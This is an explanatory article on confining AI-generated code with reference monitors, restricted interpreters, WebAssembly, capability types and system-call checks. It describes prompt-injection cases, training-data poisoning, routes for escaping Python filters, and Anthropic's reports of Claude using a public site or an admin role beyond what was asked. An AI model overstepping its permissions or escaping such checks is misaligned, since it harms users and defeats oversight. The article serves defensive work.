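# Running AI-generated code inside interpreters that check every system and database call

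## What does it mean to run learned code under mediation?

Many products run programs written by language models as soon as the model finishes writing them. An office assistant writes a few lines of Python to add up a column, and a coding agent writes and executes shell commands for hours while its user does something else. Learned code is program text that a trained model produced and that usually runs without human review. Like any other program, it can delete files, overload a database or send data to strangers. Mediation is one way to limit the damage. The program runs in an enclosure, and a trusted component intercepts every request it makes to the outside world and allows, changes or refuses it.

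The technique comes from the shared mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s, whose operators had to run programs from people they did not trust. It matters again because so few people read what models write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment, so 13.6% may be too low for people guarding their own files. These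 caveats do not explain the decline with repetition as easily.

### A program in four steps

A sales manager asks an AI assistant for last quarter's figures. The model writes a short program that queries an orders table in the company database, sums the sales by region, writes the totals to report.csv and posts the file to an internal reports service.

Commercial systems already work much like this. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a documentation page for developers, gives a similar example in which the model writes Python that queries a sales database once per region and adds up the revenue in a loop. Whenever the code calls the query function, execution pauses until the developer's software returns the rows. The addition runs without pausing inside the container, an isolated environment for running code.

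An effect is an operation by which a program reads or changes something outside itself. Three of the four steps have one.

| Step | What the program does | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Query the orders table | Calls a query function | The query goes out, rows come back |
| (b) Sum by region | Loops and adds in its own memory | Nothing |
| (c) Write report.csv | Opens a file and writes lines | A request to create and write a file, if the file lies outside the sandbox |
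| (d) Post the file | Opens a connection and sends the file | A destination and the file's contents |

Step (c) has an "if" because someone has to decide where the boundary is. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor at the edge of a small virtual machine and treats temporary files inside it as part of the agent, so the monitor never checks them. If report.csv is one of these files, the next operation to cross the boundary after the query is the upload. If the program saves it to the manager's own folder, the monitor has to check the write too. *Kairos* also defines "effect" more narrowly than the table does. It counts only outgoing operations that become observable outside once the monitor releases them, and it treats the rows returned in step (a) as an inbound event whose origin the monitor records. The table's wider definition is more useful here because a program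 cannot leak data it never read.

Step (b) never reaches the mediator. If the program adds up the wrong column, or counts cancelled orders as sales, the remaining steps still pass every check and the manager gets a false report. Step (b) could also loop forever without requesting anything, so a sandbox, the whole enclosure in which the code runs, includes limits on memory and time as well as a mediator.

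### System calls, interpreters and virtual machines

A program cannot use a disk or a network card directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system. The processor switches to a privileged mode, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the request is allowed, carries it out with its own instructions if so, and returns control to the program. Linux has more than 300 different system calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a file upload with curl, a common command-line tool for web requests, as a sequence of four calls: one opens the file, one reads it, one opens a connection and one sends the bytes. Step (d) looks much the same at this level. A mediator here receives every request the program makes to the operating system, but each request covers only a small part of what the program is doing. For example, the query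 in step (a) may arrive as bytes on a network connection, with nothing to mark them as a query.

An interpreter works at a higher level. It reads another program's text and carries out the instructions, so that program can do only what the interpreter provides for. If the interpreter has no instruction for opening files, the program cannot open one. The operator can then supply host functions, each of which is the program's only way to cause a particular effect, such as querying orders or posting to the reports service. The ordinary Python interpreter gives no such protection, because its standard library can access files, processes and the network.

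"Virtual machine" has two meanings in this field. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used it for a simulated computer with a virtual processor, an area of memory, some data streams and an isolated region of long-term storage. A whole operating system can run inside one. Language designers use the term for an interpreter that executes a compact intermediate code, such as the Java virtual machine. Either kind can have a mediator at its boundary.

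Wherever the mediator sits, it needs a policy, a set of rules for which effects to allow. For the sales report, the policy might permit reads of the orders table, writes to one folder and posts to the reports service, and refuse everything else. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that effects leave the enclosure only through the monitor and only after the monitor releases them. Authorization is the choice of which effects to release. A system can confine effects but authorize them badly. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for AI agents, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. If the sales policy permits posts to the reports service but has no rule about customer names, a program can copy those names into report.csv and pass every check by a correctly working mediator.

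### Program text and model weights

The effects of learned code depend on both the program and the model that wrote it. The program is text with a grammar, so software can parse it, list the functions it calls and reject it if it imports a forbidden library. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers with no grammar to parse. Nobody can tell from the weights which command the model will issue after reading a particular document.

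Parsing is of limited help. Sistla and colleagues point out that a single command, such as one that runs a Python script or a shell pipeline with variables in it, can perform file and network operations that are hard to predict from the text. In step (d), the text may contain only an instruction to post a file to an address stored in a variable. That address might come from a configuration file or from one of the rows that step (a) fetched, so it isn't available until the program runs, after parsing is finished.

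So a mediator acts on both text and weights at the point where they have an effect. Hempel and colleagues build on this by treating the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one opaque unit. A direct tool call, a shell command and a script the agent just wrote all reach the monitor as the same file and network operations, and the monitor doesn't need to account for why a request was made.

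The drawback is that the mediator has little information about what happened inside the process. Sistla and colleagues note that nobody can, in general, reconstruct how data moved through a process from its system calls alone. If a script reads one file and later writes another, their system therefore treats the second as containing data from the first, whether or not it does. In the running example, this rule would treat the regional totals in report.csv as if they were the raw orders. As a result, the mediator will sometimes refuse a harmless upload.

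### Requirements on the mediator

The standard requirements for a mediator come from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted a single computer to serve users with different security clearances. The study's panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, a reference monitor that checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device against a list of authorized references. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. In present terms, the monitor is the mediator and the matrix is a simple policy. Anderson wrote that the mechanism must be tamper-proof, that the system must always invoke it, and that it must be small enough for analysis and tests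 "the completeness of which can be assured".

If the system does not always invoke the mediator, code can reach the outside by a route that no rule governs, however good the policy is. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement that it always be invoked its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew three consequences that designers still overlook. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The mediator needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. A system that stores an earlier approval to save time must discard it when the permission changes. Otherwise, the sales program could keep posting to the reports service after its operator had withdrawn access.

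For AI agents, the most common gap in mediation is the script the agent runs. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between a language model and its tools that checks each tool call. It claims complete mediation, assuming a deployment in which no other path exists. That claim is fair for an agent that can only call tools. But if the same agent has an ordinary Python interpreter with network access, step (d) can open its own connection and bypass the proxy. Hempel and colleagues make this criticism of agent frameworks in general, saying that their complete mediation is an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism. Their own design also has an exception, because the agent must talk to a model that runs on a provider's servers. They treat that channel as internal and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker.

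Tampering is worse in one respect, because the checks continue and look normal. If a program can rewrite the list of permitted destinations, its upload will be approved and logged as usual. The usual defence is to separate the monitor from what it checks. The proxy in *Causality Laundering* runs in a separate process from the model, and Hempel and colleagues keep their monitor on the host machine, outside the virtual machine that holds the agent. *Agenra* uses object identity to protect the interface to its monitor within a single Python process, but says that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Such a monitor can check the tool calls that a model proposes, but a Python program written by the model should not run in the same process.

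Anderson thought small size was as important as the other two requirements, because nobody has grounds for calling a system secure unless someone can establish that its mechanism works in all cases. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that ordinary use does not establish this, because normal users do not try improper routes and so do not notice flaws that open them. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is possible only if it is small.

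Anderson's worked example met none of the requirements. The Honeywell 635 had a hardware register that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. A program called the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write anything outside that area, but most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

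This objection still applies to modern systems. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For their monitor, Sistla and colleagues list the host's kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the driver that keeps file changes provisional, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the checker, compiler and runtime of Lean 4, the language in which they prove properties of their policies. Those proofs do not cover the kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so it fails the 1972 standard on size alone. Both Sistla and colleagues and Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the isolation layer from the scope of their work. This is normal in the field, but it means that they assume part of the third requirement instead of meeting it.

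Anderson thought that the machines of his day could host a secure query system, perhaps with a programmed interpreter as its monitor, if users could do nothing except query. Learned code does not meet that condition, because a model allowed to write Python is doing general programming on its user's behalf, which Anderson considered the hard case.

### Four sources of bad code

Most harmful learned code probably comes from ordinary error, when the model misunderstands the task or picks a bad way around an obstacle. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices that involved no attacker, both of which its classifier stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The sales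 program could go wrong in the same way if the reports service were down and the model had written a fallback into step (d).

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine, only a way to plant text in material the model will read. The model then wrongly follows that text as an instruction. Hempel and colleagues cite a coding assistant that leaked private login keys after reading a doctored repository, and assistants that acted against their users after reading calendar invitations. A hijacked agent often stays within its permissions, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from legitimate work. The success rate depends heavily on the model and the test. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, Hempel and colleagues measured a 47.0% success rate against an agent with no defence. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the average success rate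 was 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards and 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

In the running example, the injected text might be in the comment field of an order. In designs like Anthropic's, the rows go to the program rather than the model, so the model reads the comment only if the program prints it. But Anthropic warns that a returned string may contain code, which a carelessly written program may execute.

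A third source is poisoning further up the supply chain. The model's program may be harmless, but a library it imports to write report.csv may do more than write the file. Or someone may have planted examples in the training set so that the model writes a harmful line whenever a certain phrase appears. Anderson called the older form of this a trap door, which an insider builds into the software and a malicious user activates later. He proposed having cleared staff write the security functions in a secure environment, but nobody can do that for a public package index or text from the whole web. Reading the generated program would not reveal a poisoned library, but a mediator at the system-call level at least receives the library's requests along with the program's own.

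Last, the generator may work against its user. Sistla and colleagues list misalignment, along with prompt injection, as a reason agents leak data or run malicious software, and Hempel and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents compromised infrastructure far outside their tasks. This threat is the closest to the malicious user of 1972, and designers of containment for advanced AI addressed it early. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) listed language rules, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and network isolation as possible layers. They thought no single layer was sufficient and proposed stacking them.

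Much of confinement's appeal is that it does not depend on which of the four is at work, whereas authorization does. When their monitor traces where a value came from, Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent does not deliberately transform values to hide their origin. They claim only confinement against an agent that does. A mistaken program that includes customer names in report.csv will usually leave them in plain text, where a check can find them. A hostile program can disguise the names in step (b) to get past the check.

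## How can an interpreter limit what generated code can do?

Until recently, most agents used single tool calls to interact with the outside world. The model names a tool and its arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's context, the text it reads before its next step. Such an agent needs no interpreter because it can use only the tools on its list. Developers have been moving to agents that write whole programs, largely because this is faster and cheaper.

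*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that called tools one at a time with an agent that wrote a single program to call them. The tools were on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Each agent ran with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks from the MCP-Bench benchmark. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two and four needed three. The program-writing agent used less text and less time on average with every model, and the difference in text grew as tasks involved more servers. The other agent often took dozens of turns to do what a program did in one.

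If the model produces the sales report through single calls, every order row passes through the model, which then has to add up the figures itself or send them to a calculator. A program adds them outside the model and returns only the totals. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for its smolagents library, gives further reasons to use code: it can nest one action inside another and keep a result in a variable, and models have seen a great deal of code in training.

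Three judges based on GPT-4o gave the two agents similar scores on most tasks, but the agent that wrote programs did worse on some of the three-server tasks, where it had to settle the whole plan in advance and sometimes left out a branch. Single calls also remained slightly better for open-ended reading and summarising. The three models are now old, so the gap on complicated plans may have narrowed.

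A program can attempt operations that aren't on any list of tools, so its limits have to be enforced another way. Designers have enforced them in the program's source code, the interpreter, the machine code and the type system.

### Filters inside the ordinary Python interpreter

The simplest approach keeps the standard Python interpreter and inspects each program before running it. Python's parser turns the text into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for one construct, such as a loop, a call or an import. A filter checks the tree and rejects the program if it finds a forbidden construct or name. If the program passes, it runs with a table of built-in functions that leaves out dangerous ones such as `open`.

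*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) presents an agent that answers questions about medicines and has a strict filter of this kind. The filter rejects nine constructs, including `while` loops, `with` blocks and class definitions. A program may import only four modules, for JSON data, mathematics, text patterns and statistics, and may call only a short list of built-ins such as `len`, `sum` and `sorted`. Under these rules the sales program could add up the orders with a `for` loop. Because `open` is not on the list, it could write report.csv only if the developer supplied a function for that. The ban on `while` prevents the most obvious kind of endless loop, but a `for` loop over a large enough range can still run for years.

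In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) have a language model write small functions that compute properties of DNA and RNA sequences. Their filter blocks a list of risky functions and allows only imports and function definitions at the top level of a file. The code then runs with a minimal set of built-ins and a restricted import mechanism. They compile the same syntax tree that the filter inspected instead of parsing the text again. This prevents a time-of-check race, in which something changes after it is checked and before it is used.

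These filters are weak because Python has reflection, which lets a running program examine and use the objects it is made of. Every Python value holds a reference to its type, types refer to other types, and functions refer to the module that defined them. Taking `open` out of the table removes only the name, and the function stays in memory because the interpreter itself uses it. A program that starts from a harmless object, such as a number or an approved module, may be able to follow references to a powerful one. The filter's designer can forbid the attribute names along known routes, but has to find every route in every approved module and every version of Python. Some functions also accept an attribute name as a string, which the program can assemble while it runs, after the filter has finished. This is why Saveliev and colleagues ban `getattr`, the best-known function of that kind.

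The people who build such filters mostly concede that filtering is not enough on its own. Saveliev and colleagues write that their checks make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that a patient adversary is "stopped only by isolating the process", which they have not attempted. Leaving the process unisolated is easier to defend in a research tool that biologists run on their own data than in a public service. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, removes the table of built-ins and adds time and memory limits, but still recommends running the interpreter in a Docker container in production. The design in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* adds a proxy because code that passes the filter might otherwise use the helper object it receives to reach the host program.

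Hugging Face's smolagents has the longest public record. Its local executor is built to load the syntax tree and carry out the operations one at a time, so the standard interpreter never runs the program directly. But reflection remains a problem, because the executor is itself a Python program and the generated code handles real Python objects. In its tutorial, Hugging Face listed three protections: the executor allowed imports only from a list, capped the number of operations, and rejected any operation it did not define. The company had never seen damage in its own use but called the executor "not watertight", since a permitted image library, for example, could fill a disk with saved pictures.

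NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that attackers could escape the filter in version 1.14.0 through modules and functions on its approved list, despite checks before and during execution. GitLab lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.17.0. Hugging Face warns in its current reference, *Python code executors*, that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to executors that run it remotely or in a container.

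Users can weaken the filter further by allowing more imports. *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against this. It argues that generated Python should handle logic, arithmetic, text and tool calls, and that developers should write separate, constrained tools for databases and other services.

### Interpreters with no way out except host functions

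Monty, a Python interpreter that the software company Pydantic wrote in Rust, gives generated code no access to the host by default. Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21* explains that Monty shares no code with the standard interpreter and runs programs on its own bytecode virtual machine. Those programs can reach files, environment settings and the network only through functions and folders that the developer has explicitly supplied.

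Step (a) of the sales report might contain the line `rows = query_orders("2026-Q3")`. In an interpreter of this kind the call goes as follows.

1. The interpreter parses the program and translates it into bytecode. Nothing in the program defines `query_orders`. The developer has registered that name as a host function.
2. The virtual machine arrives at the call, works out the argument and pauses. It passes the function's name and the string "2026-Q3" to the developer's software.
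3. That software, which runs outside the interpreter, decides whether to go ahead. It checks that the manager may see the orders and that the string names a real quarter. Then it runs a fixed query, using a database password that the generated program never holds.
4. It copies the rows into plain lists, strings and numbers and hands them back. The virtual machine continues with the next instruction.

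The copying in step 4 matters because a program given a live database connection could use everything that the connection can do. With plain values, the program can't use reflection to gain more access, because the only objects it can reach belong to the interpreter and have no powers of their own. Developers can also save a paused Monty program and resume it later, which would leave time to ask the manager before step 3.

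Unlike ordinary Python, Monty can share a process with the mediator, because the generated program is only data that the interpreter reads. A memory error in the interpreter would still expose the whole process. Monty is written in Rust, which rules out most such errors, but Docs.rs labels the project experimental and "not ready for prime time". In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, the developer Willison added a second boundary by running Monty inside WebAssembly.

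An interpreter with these limits supports a much smaller language. An early feature list for Monty, hosted by Mintlify, included a handful of standard modules and no third-party libraries, which the project does not aim to support. Class definitions were also missing, though planned. Willison did not think these gaps were a real problem for code written to call tools. He is probably right about the sales report, which needs only a loop and a few function calls, and a model that gets an error message can rewrite the program without the missing feature. But an analyst whose program depends on a numerical library needs a different sandbox, or a host function that does the calculation.

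Cloudflare, which runs a large network of web servers, has a similar system called Code Mode. According to Felendler and colleagues, generated code runs in a sandbox and calls tools through bindings. The sandbox is an isolate, a separately confined instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Programs can use the full JavaScript language, but the operator has to trust V8, which is far larger than Monty and compiles programs to machine code as they run.

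In either system, confinement does not help if the host functions allow too much. If `query_orders` accepted any database command as text, the program could delete the table. Return values can also cause harm. Felendler and colleagues built four attacks in which a malicious tool server supplied misleading text or data, and all four succeeded without any program leaving its sandbox. Two affected only the program-writing agent. In one of these, the model received an error message, followed the text in it when rewriting the failed program, and called tools that the user had never asked for. The host can limit this by returning a short error code instead of the tool's own text.

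### Restricting machine code

Interpreters are slow because they execute many machine instructions for each instruction of the program. Software fault isolation avoids most of this overhead. A tool rewrites the program's machine code so that it cannot access memory outside its own region, and the processor then runs it directly. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues described the method in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993).

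Suppose the sandbox owns the 65,536 bytes from address 0x00050000 to 0x0005FFFF. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) The program is about to write to address 0x1234ABCD, which belongs to someone else. The tool has placed two extra instructions before the write:

```
0x1234ABCD  AND  0x0000FFFF  =  0x0000ABCD
0x0000ABCD  OR   0x00050000  =  0x0005ABCD
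```

The AND keeps the address's last four hex digits and sets the others to zero. The OR then adds the sandbox's prefix, 0005, in front. The result is always between 0x00050000 and 0x0005FFFF. The two instructions redirect a bad write into the sandbox without testing the address or refusing the write, so the program can damage only its own data.

A program could defeat this by jumping straight to the write and skipping the two instructions. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserve a processor register only for masked addresses and route every write through it. If a jump skips the mask, the register still holds an older address, which is inside the sandbox. The tool masks jump targets in the same way, so the program cannot jump out of its own code.

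Google used a version of this in Native Client, a 2009 system for running compiled C and C++ programs in a web browser. Intel's processors made the jump problem harder because their instructions vary in length. If the processor starts reading in the middle of one instruction, it may run a different instruction that no checker has examined. Native Client divides the code into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross from one block to the next. Before each computed jump, a mask clears the last five bits of the target address. This rounds the address down to a multiple of 32, so the jump can land only at the start of a block. On the original 32-bit Intel version, the processor's segment registers confined reads and writes, so masks were necessary only for jumps.

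Before the program starts, a validator reads all the machine code once. It rejects the program if it finds a system call, an unmasked jump or an instruction that crosses a block boundary. The compiler can be buggy or even malicious, because the validator checks its output. In the published version, the validator was a few hundred statements of C, small enough to meet Anderson's requirement on size. The guarantee also depended on the browser's other support code for Native Client, which was larger.

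Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that all major browsers and many servers can run. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has no access to real memory addresses. Its memory is an array of bytes numbered from zero, and every read or write gives a position in that array. The engine stops the module if the position lies past the end. The engine also stores return addresses outside the array, so the module cannot overwrite them, and branches can go only to places that the format marks as legal. A C program with a memory error keeps that error when compiled to WebAssembly and can still corrupt its own data, but the damage stays inside the array.

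WebAssembly has no instruction for a system call. A module lists the functions it needs to import, and the host decides which to provide, much as in Monty. With no imports, the module can only compute. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of imports for files, clocks, random numbers and similar services. It treats files as capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it. For step (c), the host would open the reports folder and give the module a handle to it. The module would then create report.csv using a path relative to that handle. It cannot request a file by its full path on the machine, and the runtime rejects paths that lead outside the folder.

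The standard Python interpreter can run inside WebAssembly, which removes most of the danger of reflection. A program can still follow references to Python's own file functions and call them, but those functions work only through the WebAssembly module's imports, and a handle to one folder can't be used to reach others. Libraries written in pure Python work as usual, and others work if someone has compiled them for WebAssembly.

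Containers and WebAssembly sandboxes have the disadvantage of starting more slowly. Pydantic's product page for Monty compares the time to create a sandbox and run a small agent program in it. Monty took 1.2 milliseconds, WASI with the wasmtime engine about 200, a local Docker container about 900, and Pyodide, a build of standard Python for WebAssembly, about 2,700. Pydantic chose and ran these tests on its own product, so the exact ratios deserve some doubt. A difference of more than a hundredfold is plausible, though, because the slower systems all have to start something much bigger. The delay matters for an agent that runs hundreds of short programs, but hardly at all for one that works on a single task for an hour.

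### Translating the program before it runs

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the transpiler, a program that translates source code into other source code. The system, built at the bank Capital One, parses generated Python into a syntax tree and checks the tree against a configuration of allowed grammar, functions, packages and tools. It then replaces each construct with an equivalent that has additional controls. A tool call, for instance, gains a time limit and automatic retries, and goes through a proxy that executes it separately. When STELP blocks a program, a second language model uses the error log to advise the model that wrote the program, which then tries again.

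The Python version translates and executes one statement at a time, so some checks happen only when execution reaches the statement being checked. Shinde and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks something up, saves it to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the program at the forbidden last line, after the database entry has been saved. In the sales example, a program might likewise post the report before being stopped at a last line that breaks the rules. Anyone who needs all-or-nothing behaviour has to check the whole tree before execution or be able to undo the earlier effects.

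To test STELP's safety, Shinde and colleagues used the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, as safe samples. They then had Llama 3.3 70B insert faults from twelve categories into the solutions, and people removed unsuitable samples, leaving 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the safe programs. CodeShield, a pattern-matching scanner from Meta, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

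The comparison favors STELP. Shinde and colleagues wrote its configuration by hand as the smallest set of permissions under which the safe samples would run, so the test measures how well the rules fit programs they had already seen. HumanEval solutions are also small calculations that rarely use files or other outside resources, so almost any inserted file access or import stands out. Most of the blocks came from such unexpected functions or packages. The sales program has legitimate effects, which makes unsafe code harder to distinguish from safe code. Nobody wrote the unsafe samples to defeat STELP, either. Many contain ordinary bugs, such as endless loops, and a plain time limit caught some of those.

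The evidence on correctness and speed is more convincing. Shinde and colleagues ran 361 programs that fit the configuration, and all gave the expected output. Over 262 programs, each run thirty times, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93, with a worst case of 520. Loops were the slowest of the common statements, as expected of a system that intervenes at each step. With the second model's advice, the first model repaired 90.2% of samples within two attempts, though about 8% took more than ten.

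### Types that record what code can reach

A programming language can also make unsafe programs fail to compile. This approach uses object capabilities, which go back to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. In an object-capability language, a program can affect a file only if it holds an object that stands for the file. The program must be given that object and cannot make one itself, for example by guessing the file's name. Older languages of this kind, such as E, enforced the rule while the program ran. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use Scala 3's type checker to enforce much of it before the program runs.

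A type normally describes the shape of a value. For example, a function of type `Orders -> Totals` takes orders and returns totals. Scala's experimental capture checking adds a list of the capabilities that the value holds. If the summing function in step (b) also sent rows over a network connection called `net`, the compiler would infer the type `Orders ->{net} Totals`. A developer can require the plain type `Orders -> Totals`, which allows no capabilities. Code that passes the version using `net` then fails to compile, so it never runs.

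The TACIT system works with any agent that supports MCP. The agent submits Scala code, which runs only if it passes the compiler's checks. The code can reach files, commands and the network only through a library of about a thousand lines. To write report.csv, the sales program requests access to the reports folder and receives a capability that is valid inside one block of code. If the program tries to save the capability in a function for later use, the function's type includes the capability, and the compiler does not let the function leave the block. Types do not cover file paths, so the library checks at run time that each path lies inside the folder and raises an error if it does not.

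This approach works only if the compiler can track every capability. Agents therefore have to write in a "safe mode" that excludes runtime reflection, unchecked type conversions and other features that could hide a capability from the type checker. Scala's safe mode can leave out reflection entirely because ordinary Scala programs seldom need it, whereas Python's filters try to block its misuse one route at a time.

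TACIT uses the same types to protect secrets. Files in folders marked as classified arrive in a sealed wrapper. The program can apply only functions without capabilities to the contents, and the result is sealed too. If the program prints the result, the user sees the text, but the agent's model receives asterisks. A separate, trusted model can summarise the contents without unsealing them. If the orders were classified, the regional totals would be as well, and step (d) would not compile unless the operator provided an upload function that accepts sealed values.

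Odersky and colleagues tested this protection on a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injection attacks, and added 11 requests for secrets, made directly or under a pretext. They ran two models through all 131 trials, with and without the wrapper.

| Model | Trials with no leak, sealed | Trials with no leak, unsealed | Tasks completed, sealed | Tasks completed, unsealed |
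|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The difference comes mostly from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of them and Claude in 2, whereas Claude resisted all 120 injections even without the type system's protection. With so few trials, a system with a true leak rate of about 2% could still get a perfect score, so the argument for TACIT has to depend mainly on how its type system works. The completion rates are odd because they rose with more protection, which should not improve the work. Odersky and colleagues suspect the cause is their setup, in which Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

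Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the injection benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attack out of 1,926 counted as successful, and in that case the agent had merely quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. They call TACIT's task completion rate comparable to that of CaMeL, an interpreter that labels data as the program runs. This is generous to TACIT in places, since with o4-mini it completed 53% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, while CaMeL's own published figure is 81%.

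Agents performed about as well on two benchmarks when they had to write in a strict and unfamiliar language. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher writing Scala than using ordinary tool calls. Fewer than 8% of the programs needed a second attempt at compilation in any setting. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Odersky and colleagues think repairing software relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express in their library. Models seem able to learn the language from a prompt and a few examples, so the remaining objection is the work of writing a typed interface for each set of tools, which took a few hundred lines for each of the two customer-service domains.

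### Trusted bases and refused programs

Each design asks the operator to trust different software, and each turns away different programs.

| Design | What the operator has to trust | Programs it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree filter | The whole Python interpreter, every approved module, and a complete list of forbidden routes | Those with unlisted imports or banned constructs, such as classes and `while` loops in DrugClaw |
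| Monty | A new interpreter, its parser and every host function | Those that need third-party libraries or most of the standard library |
| Native Client | The validator, the runtime and the processor | Machine code from ordinary compilers |
| WebAssembly with WASI | The engine, including its compiler, and the imported functions | Those that nobody has compiled for it, or that need services WASI lacks |
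| STELP | The Python interpreter, the translator, the configuration and the tool proxy | Those that use grammar, functions or packages outside the configuration |
| TACIT | The Scala compiler, the capability library, the runtime and any local model that reads secrets | Those that use reflection or let a capability escape, and anything else that fails to type-check |

The syntax-tree filter is the weakest option in this table. It relies on as much trusted code as any other option, and a single overlooked route lets the program do anything the Python process can do. It is still useful for catching mistakes early, inside a stronger sandbox. STELP shares some of this weakness because it runs in the same Python interpreter, although its tool proxy limits what a program can do through the approved tools.

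Another reason TACIT's trusted base is large is that it includes a production compiler, which contains a great deal of code. An error in the compiler's type checker could let a bad program through. Odersky and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system but say a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode provides its promised guarantees. Library authors can also mark a module as safe without having to prove it. Proof-carrying code would remove the compiler from the trusted base by sending a checkable proof with each program, but few practical systems do this.

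For a task like the sales report, an interpreter with three or four narrow host functions, perhaps inside WebAssembly, looks like the best choice, since the program needs little else and the operator can read every function that reaches outside the interpreter. This approach is harder to use for coding agents because they have to run compilers, test suites and version control, which nobody will rewrite in a restricted language. TACIT lets an agent start such commands from an approved list, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee ends once a command is running, because the type system can't control which files it opens. They recommend running the whole system inside an operating-system sandbox.

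## How are system calls checked before they take effect?

Compilers and test suites request files and connections directly from the kernel, so a coding agent's sandbox has to check system calls. Linux allows this check in several places, and the same request looks different at each. For example, suppose ordinary Python runs the sales program as a normal Linux process. In its last two steps, the program writes report.csv to a shared folder and posts it to the reports service.

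### One file write and one network connection

The file write goes as follows.

1. Python stores the text "reports/report.csv" in the program's memory and makes the system call `openat`. The call carries only a few numbers. One is a set of flags that ask for write access. Another is a pointer, the memory address where the text begins.
2. The kernel copies the text from that address, follows the path folder by folder to the file, and checks that the user may write there.
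3. The kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a small number such as 5 that serves as the program's handle to the open file.
4. The program calls `write` with the number 5 and a pointer to the totals. The kernel copies the totals into the file and does not consult the path again.

To upload the file, the program first gets the numeric address of the reports service from a name server. It then calls `socket`, which returns another descriptor, and `connect`, which takes that descriptor and a pointer to the numeric address and port, but not the service's name. Then it sends the file.

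| Mechanism | Where it intervenes | What it receives for the file write | What it receives for the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | At the start of the system call | The call's number, the flags and a pointer | The call's number, a descriptor and a pointer |
| Landlock | Inside the kernel, once it has found the file | The file's place in the folder tree and the kind of access | The TCP port |
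| gVisor | In a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The whole call, including the path | The whole call, including the address |
| Firecracker | At the edge of a virtual machine | Changed blocks on a virtual disk | Network packets |

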